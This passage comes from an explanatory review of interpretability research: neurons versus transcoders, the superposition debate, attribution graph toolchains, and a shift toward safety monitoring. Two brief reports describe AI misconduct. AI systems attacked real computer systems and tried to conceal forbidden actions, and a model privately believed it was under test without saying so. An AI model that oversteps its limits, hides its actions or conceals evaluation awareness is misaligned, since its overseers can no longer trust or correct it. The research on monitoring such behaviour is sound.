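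Neuron features are nearly absent from the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic. Weak activations are also a problem. In sort tests, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on each unit's strongest examples, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the whole range of activations.

With 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than graphs from TopK transcoders. Keeping every neuron would raise the score to 1 but make the graph unreadable.

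In one small case, a transcoder isolated a concept that no single active neuron did. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them stands for red alone. Transcoder features at the same place combine two to four neurons each, and some respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore don't advise against transcoders in general, but they recommend using a dictionary at least four times as wide as the MLP and comparing it with a baseline of about 64 sign-split neurons. In practice, the width requirement rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

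### The case against superposition

If neurons are this usable, the reason for building dictionaries should be reconsidered. In the Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, an image model seemed to spread a car detector across a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata helped find that circuit in 2019 and now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

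The same image model, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. In versions with less capacity, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as neurons that began with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

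In Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, but the remaining 7.8% is not very sparse for an attribution graph. In a layer with 10,240 neurons, like Gemma 3 4B's, it would be about 800 neurons per token.

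They then traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later ones use it, and sorted the results into modes, or kinds of job. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used them to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, as it did for the addition features. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Of the damage from removing the neuron that a simulation could repair, this repaired 73%. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

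Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, took on three standard objections to neurons, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as at what activates it:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| One neuron activates on unrelated inputs | It contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
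| Representations change between layers | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Changing a fact usually takes many neurons, but most of them represent related concepts |

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" both times. An automated description of when it activates doesn't include the name. This consistency answers the first objection only for outputs, and someone reading a graph would still have to find out why the neuron was active.

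Linsefors (2026) takes a narrower position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream needs compression much more. If this is right, neurons could replace transcoders in an attribution graph, but QK attributions would still need SAEs on the residual stream.

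The choice of test data remains a weak point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire which texts its results came from and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. These are fair requests, since a tool for finding unexpected behaviour has to work on unusual inputs.

### Safety work without full decomposition

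Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for practical tasks in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but trained classifiers usually did better than neurons. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also make it simpler to compare a fine-tuned model with its base, because each neuron in one model has a counterpart with the same index in the other. A crosscoder has to learn this correspondence, and its L1 penalty can distort it.

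In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey (2026) wrote that the priorities of Anthropic's team had also shifted substantially over the past year. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

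Lindsey gives practical reasons for moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch less. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, had described a similar move a year earlier.

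Some newer tools keep only one part of the SAE. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) still train an encoder and decoder to reconstruct activations, but both are copies of the language model, and a written description replaces the sparse features between them. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Most attribution graph methods don't apply here because there are no features to label or connect with edges.

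### Which parts outlast the dictionary

With neurons as nodes, much more of the toolchain stays in use:

| Part | What happens to it in a neuron graph |
|---|---|
| Dictionary training, sparsity penalties and activation storage | Dropped, apart from an optional linear correction |
| TopK selection | Kept, to choose which neurons count as active |
| Edge computation | Adapted to gated neurons |
| Pruning and the graph interface | Kept |
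| KL divergence, replacement score and sort tests | Kept |
| Reconstruction error | Kept, but a poor guide to how well the replacement predicts |
| Labels | Adapted, with one for each sign and more attention to outputs |

Error nodes are still needed, because pruning neurons also leaves part of the MLP's output unexplained. Faults from dictionary training disappear, including dead features and differences between training runs. Neurons can still be polysemantic, and attention circuits are still missing.

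Neuronpedia, which began as a reference for GPT-2's neurons, now also hosts methods that don't use a learned dictionary. In October 2026, Anthropic linked to a demo there of the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens is one linear map per layer, estimated from the model's Jacobians.
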